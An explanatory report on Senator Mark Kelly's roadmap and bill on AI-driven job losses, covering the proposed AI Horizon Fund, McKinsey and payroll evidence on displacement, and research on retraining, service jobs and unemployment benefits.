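# Mark Kelly on AI Job Displacement and Protections for American Workers

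## Who is Mark Kelly, and what has he proposed on AI and jobs?

Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot and Space Shuttle astronaut, has been a Democratic U.S. senator for Arizona since 2020. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) could put millions of Americans out of work, and that the companies profiting from it should pay to protect workers. He first set out a full plan in *AI for America*, a roadmap his office published on 17 September 2025. On 24 September 2026, he turned part of it into a bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act (S.5518). Both center on the AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund that large technology companies would pay for.

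### Before the roadmap

In 2022 Kelly played a key role in negotiating the CHIPS Act, a bipartisan law to expand semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, according to *Mark Kelly*, Axios's report on the roadmap's release. The law subsidized an industry that the federal government wanted to grow, whereas the AI Horizon Fund would take money from an industry that is already growing fast and put it into public programs.

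The FAIR Contributions Act, a smaller bill from March 2023 that Kelly backed, looks more like the fund (Senator Todd Young's office, 2023). It would have directed the Federal Communications Commission to study whether large internet companies could pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and broadband service, and to consider digital advertising as one possible source of the money. Backing a study doesn't show that Kelly was ready to tax anyone in 2023. But the act already included the idea of a public fund financed by technology companies, and digital advertising reappears in both the roadmap and the bill.

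Roll Call called Kelly a much-discussed presidential hopeful for 2028 in *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), and Axios read his roadmap as an attempt to become a major Democratic voice on AI. This political context helps explain the roadmap's timing and publicity.

### From the roadmap to the bill

Kelly presented the roadmap on the day of its release at an Axios summit in Washington. "I kind of felt like we were lacking a real plan," he told Punchbowl News, in an interview that Senator Mark Kelly's office excerpted in *In the News*. At the summit he appealed to competition with China and to the companies' own interest, arguing that AI firms need customers and that people without jobs make poor ones. He said that legislation would come "eventually." Two days later he appeared by video at an Arizona State University event on the plan, which ASU News covered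 in *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training* (2025). Julie Su, a former acting secretary of labor, also spoke at the event.

On 11 March 2026 Kelly spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, at an event titled *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World*. According to Brookings, he had already introduced two bills on public awareness and literacy about AI. He still gave no firm date for larger legislation, though MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he expected support from both parties. When he introduced the larger bill six months later, it had no co-sponsors.

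Between the roadmap and the bill, Kelly found a Republican partner, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, for a more modest effort. They led a letter asking the Trump administration to build the AI principles of the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions, into federal AI policy and purchasing. According to *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, from Kelly's office, the letter concerned people who still have jobs. It called for employers to tell workers how they use AI and what data they collect, and for workers to have recourse when an automated system affects their assignments, evaluations or employment. Kelly similarly argues in the roadmap that workers need bargaining power through a union to benefit from AI.

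Kelly announced the bill in a speech on the Senate floor on 22 September 2026. Blog for Arizona, a liberal politics site, printed long extracts in *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a* (2026). He compared AI policy to flying the shuttle, where a pilot watches the instruments and acts when an alarm sounds, and he accused President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson of ignoring the alarm. He also took a harder line on making companies pay than he had in the roadmap. There he mostly appealed to their self-interest, asking them to be "good partners" and arguing that a skilled workforce and a sound power grid would serve their own growth. In the speech he treated payment as something they owed, saying that they were getting rich from a technology trained on humanity's research and work, and that his bill would make them "give some of that wealth back to us".

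He introduced the bill two days later. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed it the same day. Kelly's office collected their statements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

Other members of Congress were working on the same problem. In October, the CBS News article *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* described a series of recent bills, many built around training. On 23 October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill that would rewrite the rules for unemployment benefits (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

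Two research groups, the Economic Dignity Lab and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, scheduled a public conversation with Kelly about S.5518 for 2 December 2026 at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. Their announcement, *Policies to Put Workers First in the AI Era*, acknowledged that the depth, breadth and speed of job losses "remain highly uncertain" but argued for preparing anyway. Gene Sperling, who directs the Economic Dignity Lab, had already endorsed the bill in September.

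Two days after that date, TIME published Kelly's essay *The AI Race America Needs to Win*. In 2025 he had warned that the United States would fall behind China without the right framework. In the essay he still described a race, but with a different goal: "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans."

### What the roadmap covers, and what the bill takes from it

The first of the roadmap's four parts is the AI Horizon Fund. In *Kelly Releases AI for America*, Senator Mark Kelly's office presented the fund as an answer to the "often-ignored question" of how to pay for the rest. Kelly wants the fund's spending to be mandatory, meaning it would continue each year without a new vote in Congress. He names several possible revenue sources, including charges for heavy use of power, water and land, and calls the list "a starting point for conversation".

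The second part is about workers. It begins from a forecast of 12 million job transitions by 2030, meaning moves from one occupation to another, which may or may not follow a layoff. Kelly then makes six recommendations:

- training designed jointly by employers, unions and colleges
- more skilled jobs in the supply chains for chips and energy equipment
- credentials that an employer in Georgia would trust even if the worker earned them in Arizona
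- AI courses at public job centers
- an adjustment program for people whose work AI disrupts, with higher unemployment benefits
- better federal data on how AI is changing employment

The third part covers data centers. Kelly's main principle is that companies that need new power plants and water systems should pay for them, so that the cost isn't added to household bills. The fourth part, on public trust, is the least detailed. He calls for rigorous testing of AI models before release and monitoring afterwards, but much of the rest is open questions, such as how the military should use AI and how to protect children from it.

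The bill mainly covers the roadmap's fund and its proposals for workers. According to Roll Call, three new taxes would finance the fund, which would pay for small-business programs, higher unemployment benefits and paid service jobs that lead into careers. Senator Mark Kelly's office likewise describes a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Coverage at the time sometimes confused the bill's version of the fund with the roadmap's. The day before the bill was introduced, O'Sullivan (2026) wrote in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* that the fund would also pay for infrastructure to meet growing power and water needs, as Kelly had described it in the roadmap.

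Kelly has pursued other parts of the roadmap in separate legislation. He joined two Republican senators from Indiana, Jim Banks and Todd Young, on the AI DATA Act, which would modernize federal labor market surveys, in line with the last of his six worker recommendations (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*). He and Young also introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, on protecting American AI systems from theft and attack (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). In 2026 he previewed a bill to bring developers and local communities together early in AI building projects (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *ICYMI*).

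A policy paper like the roadmap doesn't bind anyone, so it can name a goal, suggest several ways to pay for it and leave the figures for later. A bill is a proposed law and has to specify who pays, who receives, how much and from what date, often by amending existing laws. It becomes law only if the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. If that hasn't happened when the two-year Congress ends, the bill dies and its sponsor has to start again.

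Kelly's bill is more specific than his roadmap, for example on unemployment benefits. In the roadmap he asks for "more generous unemployment insurance" without giving a figure, while in the bill he sets a floor of 75 percent of former pay for 26 weeks. With those figures, economists can estimate the cost and opponents can criticize the specifics.

### The programs that the proposals build on

Most of what Kelly proposes for workers would enlarge or repair programs that already exist, so it helps to know how they operate.

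Unemployment insurance pays temporary benefits to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Each state runs its own system within broad federal rules, so the amount and duration of benefits vary by state, as Blake explains. The usual maximum is 26 weeks, though some states offer fewer. After a worker files a claim, the state checks why they lost the job and what they recently earned. Those who qualify collect a weekly payment while they look for work. Someone without recent earnings, such as a graduate who has never had a job, generally gets nothing.

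The wage replacement rate is the weekly benefit divided by former weekly pay. States typically set the benefit as a fraction of past earnings, up to a cap. Suppose a state pays half of former wages, up to $400 a week. A worker who earned $600 a week collects $300, a replacement rate of 50 percent. A worker who earned $1,600 collects $400 instead of $800 because of the cap, a rate of only 25 percent. At 75 percent with no cap, the two would collect $450 and $1,200. So a promised rate means little for better-paid workers unless we know what happens to the cap. Wyden's bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), has separate sections on the number of weeks, the minimum replacement of wages and the maximum benefit.

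An apprenticeship combines paid on-the-job training with classes and leads to a recognized credential. The employer hires the apprentice at the start, and pay normally rises with skill. Unions and employers often run these programs together, and Kelly refers to "the proven union apprenticeship model" in the roadmap. Apprenticeships appeal to displaced workers because they earn a wage while they train. But an apprenticeship can't begin until an employer is hiring, whereas a college can add seats to a course whether or not local firms want the graduates.

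The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) is the main federal law funding job training. Under it, the federal government sends money to the states, and local workforce boards use it to oversee American Job Centers, where people can get help with a job search or a referral to training. An eligible worker may receive an individual training account, which works much like a voucher. The worker picks a course from an approved list, and the public system pays the provider. Kelly wants to expand these accounts and have Congress require the job centers and their partner agencies to offer AI training.

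Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers, or a union or employer acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor. They could claim the benefits only if officials investigated and found that imports or offshoring had contributed to the layoffs. Kelly writes in the roadmap that approaches like TAA "too often failed workers" and lacked money, and he wants the new adjustment program to reach people earlier.

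Unemployment insurance involves no such investigation, so a laid-off worker doesn't have to show whether a robot, a recession or a foreign competitor was to blame. In *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. A program only for workers displaced by AI would need some version of the TAA test, which would be hard to apply because a company that cuts staff while adopting AI usually has other reasons for cutting too.

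## How many jobs does Kelly think AI will cost, and does the evidence agree?

Kelly relies on other people's forecasts of job losses. His main figure, 12 million, comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, and he has applied it to two very different groups, people changing occupation and people out of work. The evidence so far better fits his narrower claim that graduates will struggle to find a first job. Payroll records through June 2026 show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI.

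### What Kelly has claimed

In the roadmap his office published in 2025, Senator Mark Kelly writes cautiously that "we could see 12 million job transitions by 2030," as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. Recent graduates could find entry-level jobs harder to get, and mid-career workers may see their roles redefined. He concedes that experts disagree, with some seeing AI as a threat to secure jobs and others as a chance to create new ones. He is alarmed mainly because AI may not change the labor market as gradually as earlier technologies did.

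He goes further when he speaks. On the day he released the roadmap, he told Axios there was "a possibility we could have millions of people put out of work". *Mark Kelly Warns Big Companies Will Use AI To Slash Jobs* (Gairola, 2026) reproduces a 9 March 2026 post on X in which he wrote that big companies "are signaling they'll use AI to shrink their workforce" and that too many Americans already felt the impact.

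Two days later, at Brookings, Kelly made his strongest claim, citing estimates that by 2030, or a couple of years after, "we could wind up with 12 million unemployed people", according to MeriTalk. He also said, "I don't think anybody knows for sure."

Twelve million unemployed people would be roughly 7 percent of the workforce, a level seen in serious recessions. Senator Bernie Sanders's office has warned of much larger losses, saying AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

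In December 2026, Kelly said at Georgetown that "almost nothing else matters" for parents who are out of work and unable to feed their children, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The "finish line" in his TIME essay that week is a goal, not a forecast.

### Where the 12 million comes from

An endnote in the roadmap leads to *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, a July 2023 report from McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. The researchers modeled how demand for different kinds of work would change between 2022 and 2030, and estimated that 11.8 million people in shrinking occupations might need to move to another line of work.

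AI was only one of the causes they modeled, along with older forms of automation, federal spending on infrastructure, the shift to clean energy, the aging of the population, e-commerce and remote work. They estimated that automation could take over 21.5 percent of working hours by 2030 without generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) and 29.5 percent with it, so generative AI accounted for only about a quarter of those hours.

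Nearly ten million of the 12 million moves would come from food service, customer service and sales, office support, and production work. The researchers expected the occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as science, engineering and law, to keep adding jobs. So Kelly's figure mostly covers workers like cashiers and clerks, and we can learn little from it about the graduates he also worries about.

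A transition is also different from a lost job. A cashier who quits on Friday and starts as a health aide on Monday has made a transition without becoming unemployed. A programmer who is laid off and takes six months to find another programming job has lost a job but hasn't made a transition, because the occupation is the same. A graduate whom nobody hires has neither lost a job nor made a transition.

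The researchers made no forecast of total employment. On whether generative AI might wipe out jobs, they wrote that their work "does not lead us to that conclusion," though they couldn't rule out short-term losses. They forecast about 1.5 million occupational shifts a year, compared with the almost 2.9 million a year they counted between 2019 and 2022, or 8.6 million in total. By the end of 2022 employment was back at its 2019 level, and many of the people who changed occupations had found better-paid work. But employers were competing for those workers, and people who have to move during a slump may fare worse.

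If Kelly was referring to this forecast at Brookings, he misdescribed it by presenting an estimate of how many people might change occupation, for many reasons, as an estimate of how many might have no work.

### McKinsey's newer forecast

The 2023 forecast came out eight months after ChatGPT. McKinsey published a new one on 29 September 2026, five days after Kelly introduced his bill. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026) estimated that automation could cut demand for labor by the equivalent of roughly 36 million jobs over the next decade, but expected growth in AI and the wider economy to create demand for more than 40 million.

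| | 2023 forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to 2030 | The decade to 2035 |
| Workers who may need to change occupation | 11.8 million | About 11 million (range: 6 to 16 million) |
| Work that automation could take over | 29.5 percent of hours | The equivalent of about 36 million jobs |
| Total employment | No forecast | More jobs than today |

The newer estimate works out to about 1.1 million moves a year, fewer than in the 2023 forecast. The two models differ, so the comparison is loose, but McKinsey's estimate didn't rise after three years of rapid progress in AI.

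The reassuring total is open to doubt. Ramírez and colleagues say their figures come from a model under a base set of assumptions, and part of their optimism rests on new jobs "that we cannot yet imagine". AI might do some of those jobs too. Timing also matters, because a worker who loses a job in 2028 can't wait until 2034 for a new one.

Even so, the forecast supports Kelly's view that many workers will need help. Only about one in seven of those who have to move to other work could do it with little or no retraining. Almost half would face large skill gaps, take lower pay or need extra credentials.

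In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, McKinsey partners Eric Kutcher and Catlin (2026) expect an average of 770,000 workers a year to move between broad occupational groups, 3.6 times the historical rate. The pandemic caused a similar surge, they write, but it lasted only a year or two. An administrative assistant, for example, already does tasks that take up about 58 percent of a project manager's time, but many employers want project managers to have a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about 20 percent of the skills that a home health aide needs, and the new job would probably still be low-paid.

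### What has happened to employment so far

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They followed the same firms throughout and sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure," a rating of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several prominent studies similarly match exposure ratings with employment records and look for a correlation.

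Across all ages, the economists found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others, which is the study's headline number. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

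The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job less exposed to AI is still employed, but widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Over the whole period, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent, though that is a poor result given that employment grew in every older age group.

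Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it more to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The case for AI is weaker because the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records. Their sample also has too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs to represent the whole economy.

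The employment gap for young workers, however, remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the most common rival explanation. AI seems likely to be contributing, but nobody can yet say how much.

Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in AI-exposed work in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. They date the start of the slowdown to 2022, but ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that year, which makes it harder to attribute the slowdown to AI alone.

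Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the free-market Mercatus Center, raised a similar doubt at a Senate hearing in July 2026. "Early evidence does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss," she said, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She thought the figures for young workers suggested slower hiring rather than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major AI models came out. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, told the same hearing that AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing". He thought the greater risk was that workers would lose the early jobs where they gain experience.

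The evidence supports some of Kelly's claims better than others. His 2025 claim about graduates is better supported now than when he made it, and his claim about redefined roles fits what Clark described. His March 2026 post is harder to judge. Companies may well be signaling cuts, but an announcement doesn't show that AI caused them. Federal law doesn't yet require employers to disclose whether AI played a part in a mass layoff, though a bill discussed at the hearing would. Kelly also said in 2025 that AI could put millions out of work. That remains possible, but the data through mid-2026 show no sign of it.

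### Do AI companies need workers to have jobs?

Kelly told Axios that "AI companies need customers" and won't have any if people don't have jobs. He meant this as a reason for the companies to support his plan willingly, but it's a weak reason because no single company would gain much by acting on it.

Suppose a firm saves $40,000 a year by replacing a support agent who costs $50,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000. The agent now spends, say, $20,000 less a year, but that loss is spread over hundreds of businesses. If 1 percent of the money would have gone to the agent's old employer, the employer loses $200 in sales. The AI company gains $10,000 and loses at most the agent's $20-a-month subscription, so both companies gain far more than they lose.

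If every employer does the same, the lost sales add up, and they might all be better off if they had all held back. But each employer still gains by going ahead, whatever the others do. Economists call this a collective action problem, and appealing to employers' self-interest doesn't solve it. A tax on every large company might, so the argument fits the compulsory charges in Kelly's bill better than the partnership he asked for in the roadmap.

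Even for the industry as a whole, the argument depends on where the $40,000 goes. Either the firm's owners get it or its customers do, through lower prices, and they spend some of it. Total spending falls only if they spend less of it than the worker would have and the government and the central bank don't make up the difference. The first condition is plausible when the owners are rich.

The argument is weakest in the most extreme scenario. The economist Anton Korinek, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes, has suggested that with sufficiently advanced AI "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Companies could then do well by selling to each other and to people who live off their investments.

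Kelly makes a better appeal to self-interest in the roadmap, where he warns that the AI industry could run short of skilled people. Justin Heck, a researcher at the advocacy group Opportunity@Work, made a related point at the July hearing when he said that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may lose its way of developing future managers. The company would bear some of that harm itself, but its incentive to train workers is still incomplete because it can hope to hire people its rivals have trained.

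### Should Congress act before the losses are certain?

Kelly argues that waiting could be worse than acting. He told the Brookings audience that he didn't want to look back in 20 years with "a tremendous amount of regret" about a failure to act. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, drew on his career building internet platforms in an endorsement that Kelly's office published with the bill, writing that policy arrived "years after the consequences did". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now.

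If Congress waits until job losses show up clearly in national statistics, help will probably reach the first wave of workers too late. Kelly took a year to get from a roadmap to a bill with no co-sponsors, and new programs take more time to set up after a law passes. AI is improving faster than that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an increase in AI performance on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024.

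But the risk of waiting doesn't justify every early measure. The cost of a policy if the forecast turns out to be wrong also matters. Unemployment benefits limit that cost because the government pays most of the money only when people lose jobs. A higher benefit would still cost more in an ordinary year, when people lose work for other reasons, but Congress wouldn't have to guess which occupations AI will hit.

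Training for particular occupations does require a guess about future demand. In 2023 McKinsey Global Institute expected demand for science and technology jobs to grow by 23 percent by 2030. That may still prove right for those jobs as a whole, but employment of the youngest workers has since fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development. A student who chose a coding course in 2023 because of that forecast could have graduated into one of the weakest parts of the job market.

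## What would Kelly do for workers, and would it help?

Kelly would train people for new jobs, pay some of them to do public service, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of former pay. The higher benefits would help most reliably because they go straight to people who have just lost their wages. Training is harder to judge because programs built around the needs of particular industries have raised earnings by 12 percent or more in randomized trials, but federal training vouchers have a much weaker record.

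The table compares Kelly's two plans, drawing on Roll Call's account of the bill and on supporters' statements that Senator Mark Kelly's office collected.

| Measure | Roadmap (2025) | Bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Union apprenticeships, college courses, partnerships with employers | Money for job training and apprenticeships |
| Credentials | Shared courses and tests, so that other states' employers trust them | Paid work that carries a credential |
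| AI literacy | Required at public job centers | Included |
| Paid service jobs | None in the recommendations for workers | Grants for service jobs that lead into careers |
| New businesses | One option for displaced workers | Programs for entrepreneurs and small businesses |
| Labor data | Better surveys and real-time reporting | Mainly in a separate bill, the AI DATA Act |
| Unemployment benefits | "More generous" | At least 75 percent of former pay for 26 weeks |
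| Workers' say over AI | Bargaining, advance notice, limits on surveillance | Labor experts on the council overseeing the fund |

### Training and apprenticeships

Kelly wants the AI Horizon Fund to pay for courses that employers, unions and colleges design together for particular industries. Many of the jobs he wants to train people for are physical. In his office's roadmap, he suggests training people in clean energy trades through the construction of energy infrastructure for data centers. He would also expand youth apprenticeships and reward companies that teach their staff to use AI.

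The shortest training program he cites is Quick Start at the Maricopa community colleges in Arizona, which prepares people for semiconductor jobs in ten days. A displaced worker loses little income by taking a course that short. But ten days is only enough for the basics, and the course helps only if the chip plants are hiring. Kelly doesn't say in the roadmap how many graduates found jobs.

At an Arizona State University (ASU) event in September 2025, Kelly said the fund would support training at universities like ASU, community colleges and unions, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to "foot the entire bill," according to ASU News. Michael Crow, ASU's president, argued for learning that people can return to throughout their lives, and later endorsed the bill, citing its provisions on AI literacy and mid-career workers. Crow knows the subject well, but his university could also receive money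 from the fund.

Kelly wants training programs across the country to share courses and tests, with data centers and their suppliers advising on what to teach. Shared credentials would address a real problem for people who have to move to find work, because an employer who doesn't recognize a certificate can't tell how much its holder knows and may hire someone else. Industry advice should keep the courses relevant, though companies have an incentive to favor skills that are useful mainly to them.

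The case for AI literacy courses at job centers is less clear. They could help people whose jobs are changing rather than disappearing, but knowing how to use a chatbot is unlikely to be enough for a clerk whose occupation is shrinking.

### Does retraining work?

Kelly criticizes Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, as underfunded and slow to keep up with the labor market. The evidence on its results is mixed. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments* (Schochet et al., 2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year.

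Hyman (2018) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, using what looks like a fairer comparison. Some officials who decided TAA petitions were more lenient than others, so whether workers qualified depended partly on luck. Those who qualified gave up about $10,000 in wages while they trained, but over ten years they earned roughly $50,000 more in total. By the end of the decade, their yearly advantage had disappeared. A four-year study includes most of the cost of a long course but only part of the return, which may explain some of the disagreement.

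The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds the individual training accounts that Kelly wants to expand. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) tested similar help under the law that WIOA replaced, randomly assigning job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of service. One-on-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding money for training made no measurable difference over 30 months. Some people who weren't offered the money found other ways to train, so the study may underestimate what training can do. Even so, the result gives little support for expanding the accounts alone.

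Training designed for a particular industry has done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent, which would be $3,600 to $10,200 a year for someone earning $30,000. The gains came largely from moving people into better-paid jobs, not just from getting more of them into work.

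Kelly's partnerships between employers, unions and colleges resemble these programs, but he leaves out features that may explain their success, such as screening applicants for basic skills and motivation and giving them support beyond the classroom. A national program open to everyone would probably have smaller effects. The choice of industry matters too. Per Scholas, one of the most successful programs in the trials, trained New Yorkers for entry-level computer support jobs, and AI can now do much of that work.

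Apprenticeships also look promising, though the evidence is weaker. In *An Effectiveness Assessment and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Registered Apprenticeship in 10 States*, Reed and colleagues (2012) estimated that six years after starting, apprentices earned about $6,600 a year more than comparable people who hadn't taken part. But the apprenticeships weren't randomly assigned, and people who get one and stick with it might have done well anyway.

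In a single sentence of the roadmap, Kelly suggests using the Labor Department's Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment program, which calls in people on unemployment benefits to check their eligibility and help with their job search. This is one of the roadmap's better-supported ideas. In *Impact of the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Initiative in Nevada*, Michaelides and colleagues (2012) found through a randomized comparison that an earlier version of the program cut the time people spent on benefits by about three weeks. That result fits what Fortson and colleagues found about help from staff, and meetings like these cost far less than a college course. But the meetings can't do much if there are too few suitable jobs.

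### Paid service jobs and new businesses

The service jobs are the bill's most important addition for recent graduates, because those who have never worked generally can't claim unemployment benefits. According to Roll Call, Kelly's grants would pay for service that leads to jobs based on "human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication, and relationship-based work." Tutoring or caring for older people might qualify.

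In an endorsement that Senator Mark Kelly's office published, Gene Sperling, a former director of the National Economic Council, called for using national service this way. He argued that it could give entry-level workers the experience and judgment they would otherwise have gained in their first jobs.

Past programs that paid for temporary jobs have had mixed results. Cummings and Bloom (2020) reviewed 13 of them in *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* Most raised employment while the subsidy lasted, but fewer did so afterward. Many participants had been in prison or had depended on welfare, so the results may not carry over to college graduates. Year Up, which Katz and colleagues reviewed, is a closer match. It gives young adults several months of training followed by an internship with a company, and it raised their earnings substantially. The internship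 introduced them to an employer who might hire them, which a service job at a charity may not do.

Pay is another concern. Care work is hard to automate but often badly paid, so a service job could lead to a secure career that few graduates want. How much the grants help depends largely on which occupations they support and whether employers commit to hiring people afterwards.

Kelly's roadmap mentions starting a business as one path for displaced workers, and his bill would fund programs to help them do it. AI could make this easier, since one person can now do work that used to take several employees. But the evidence on business training is discouraging. In *Behind the GATE Experiment* (2015), Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman analyzed a randomized trial of free training for people who wanted to start a business. The training increased business ownership at first, but they found no lasting benefits.

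### Higher unemployment benefits

At the bill's minimum of 75 percent, a laid-off Arizona worker who had earned $1,200 a week would collect $900 a week, or $23,400 over 26 weeks.

Arizona calculates weekly benefits as 4 percent of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, which would be $624 for this worker. But the cap that took effect in July 2022 limits the payment to $320 a week, which is 27 percent of the worker's former pay and comes to $8,320 over 26 weeks. Arizona also stops paying after 24 weeks when unemployment in the state is low. The bill would nearly triple this worker's benefit.

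The calculation assumes that the federal minimum would override state caps, which it must do to guarantee 75 percent to everyone who qualifies. Roll Call reports no separate federal cap. Without one, a software engineer who earned $4,000 a week would collect $3,000 a week, or $78,000 over 26 weeks. Much of the money would then go to people who probably have savings. A federal cap set well above Arizona's would save money and still protect most workers.

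The civil rights leader Al Sharpton said the bill's safety net is for people who lose work "through no fault of their own," the usual test for unemployment insurance. A laid-off worker wouldn't have to prove that AI was responsible.

The main objection is that people may take longer to find work when benefits are higher. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, cites earlier American research in which a 10 percent increase in benefits lengthened unemployment by 4 to 8 percent. Raising a worker's benefit from 50 to 75 percent of former pay is a 50 percent increase, so if the same relationship held, 20 weeks of unemployment would become 24 to 28 weeks. This estimate is rough at best, because most of the research concerned smaller increases.

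Longer unemployment isn't always a waste, however. Chetty estimated that about 60 percent of the effect comes from people who would otherwise run out of cash and have to take the first job available. The benefit gives them time to look for a better match. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong and colleagues found that the extra $600 a week the government paid during the pandemic greatly increased spending but had only a small effect on how quickly people found work. Jobs were unusually scarce in 2020, so Kelly's increase could slow job-finding more in a normal year, but the pandemic would be the better guide if AI made jobs scarce again.

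### Workers' say over AI

In the roadmap, Kelly also wants to influence what happens before anyone loses a job. He wants workers to have union bargaining power and raises the possibility of rethinking the work week as productivity rises. Julie Su, the former acting labor secretary, made a similar argument at the ASU event. According to ASU News, she said that workers had taken part in the debate over earlier technologies such as the assembly line, and that this debate led to protections like the minimum wage and the 40-hour week.

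Kelly says workers facing major disruption need more advance notice so they can decide whether to retrain, look for another job or start a business. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Kelly doesn't say how much longer the notice should be. Many useful retraining courses last longer than 60 days, so a worker with six months' notice could finish one while still being paid.

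He also wants federal rules against "intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management." These rules could cover, for example, software that records every pause in an employee's typing or cuts someone's shifts without a manager checking the decision.

The letter Kelly led with Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, backing the AI principles of the AFL-CIO union federation, goes into more detail about how employers should make decisions. "Human judgment must remain central," they wrote, according to Kelly's office. They also asked the Trump administration to include unions and frontline workers when it makes AI policy. The government could act on part of this without a new law by building the principles into its own AI purchases, but the administration is free to ignore the letter.

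Roll Call's list of the bill's measures includes none of these workplace rules. The unions that endorsed the bill praised Kelly for giving workers a say, and the council overseeing the AI Horizon Fund would include labor experts. A seat on the council would give labor influence over how the government spends the fund's money, but it wouldn't let a warehouse worker challenge a decision made by software. Rules on notice and bargaining would cost the government little and could prevent some of the harm that the bill would otherwise pay to repair.

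### Better labor data

Kelly wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report in near real time on where companies use AI, which jobs are growing or shrinking, and whether retrained workers find work. He would also update the job classifications that officials use to decide which courses to fund.

Most of this appears in his bipartisan AI DATA Act. PRIA's *AI DATA Act*, a summary of the bill, lists new monthly and annual surveys, quarterly questions for industry, and surveys that follow the same people over time. The last of these could be the most valuable, because they could show whether people found other work, what it paid, and whether a training course helped. Payroll records can show that a company hired fewer young programmers, but not always what happened to the people it didn't hire. The survey data would come too late for the first workers affected, but it could keep the government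 from spending years funding the wrong courses.

### How do rival proposals compare?

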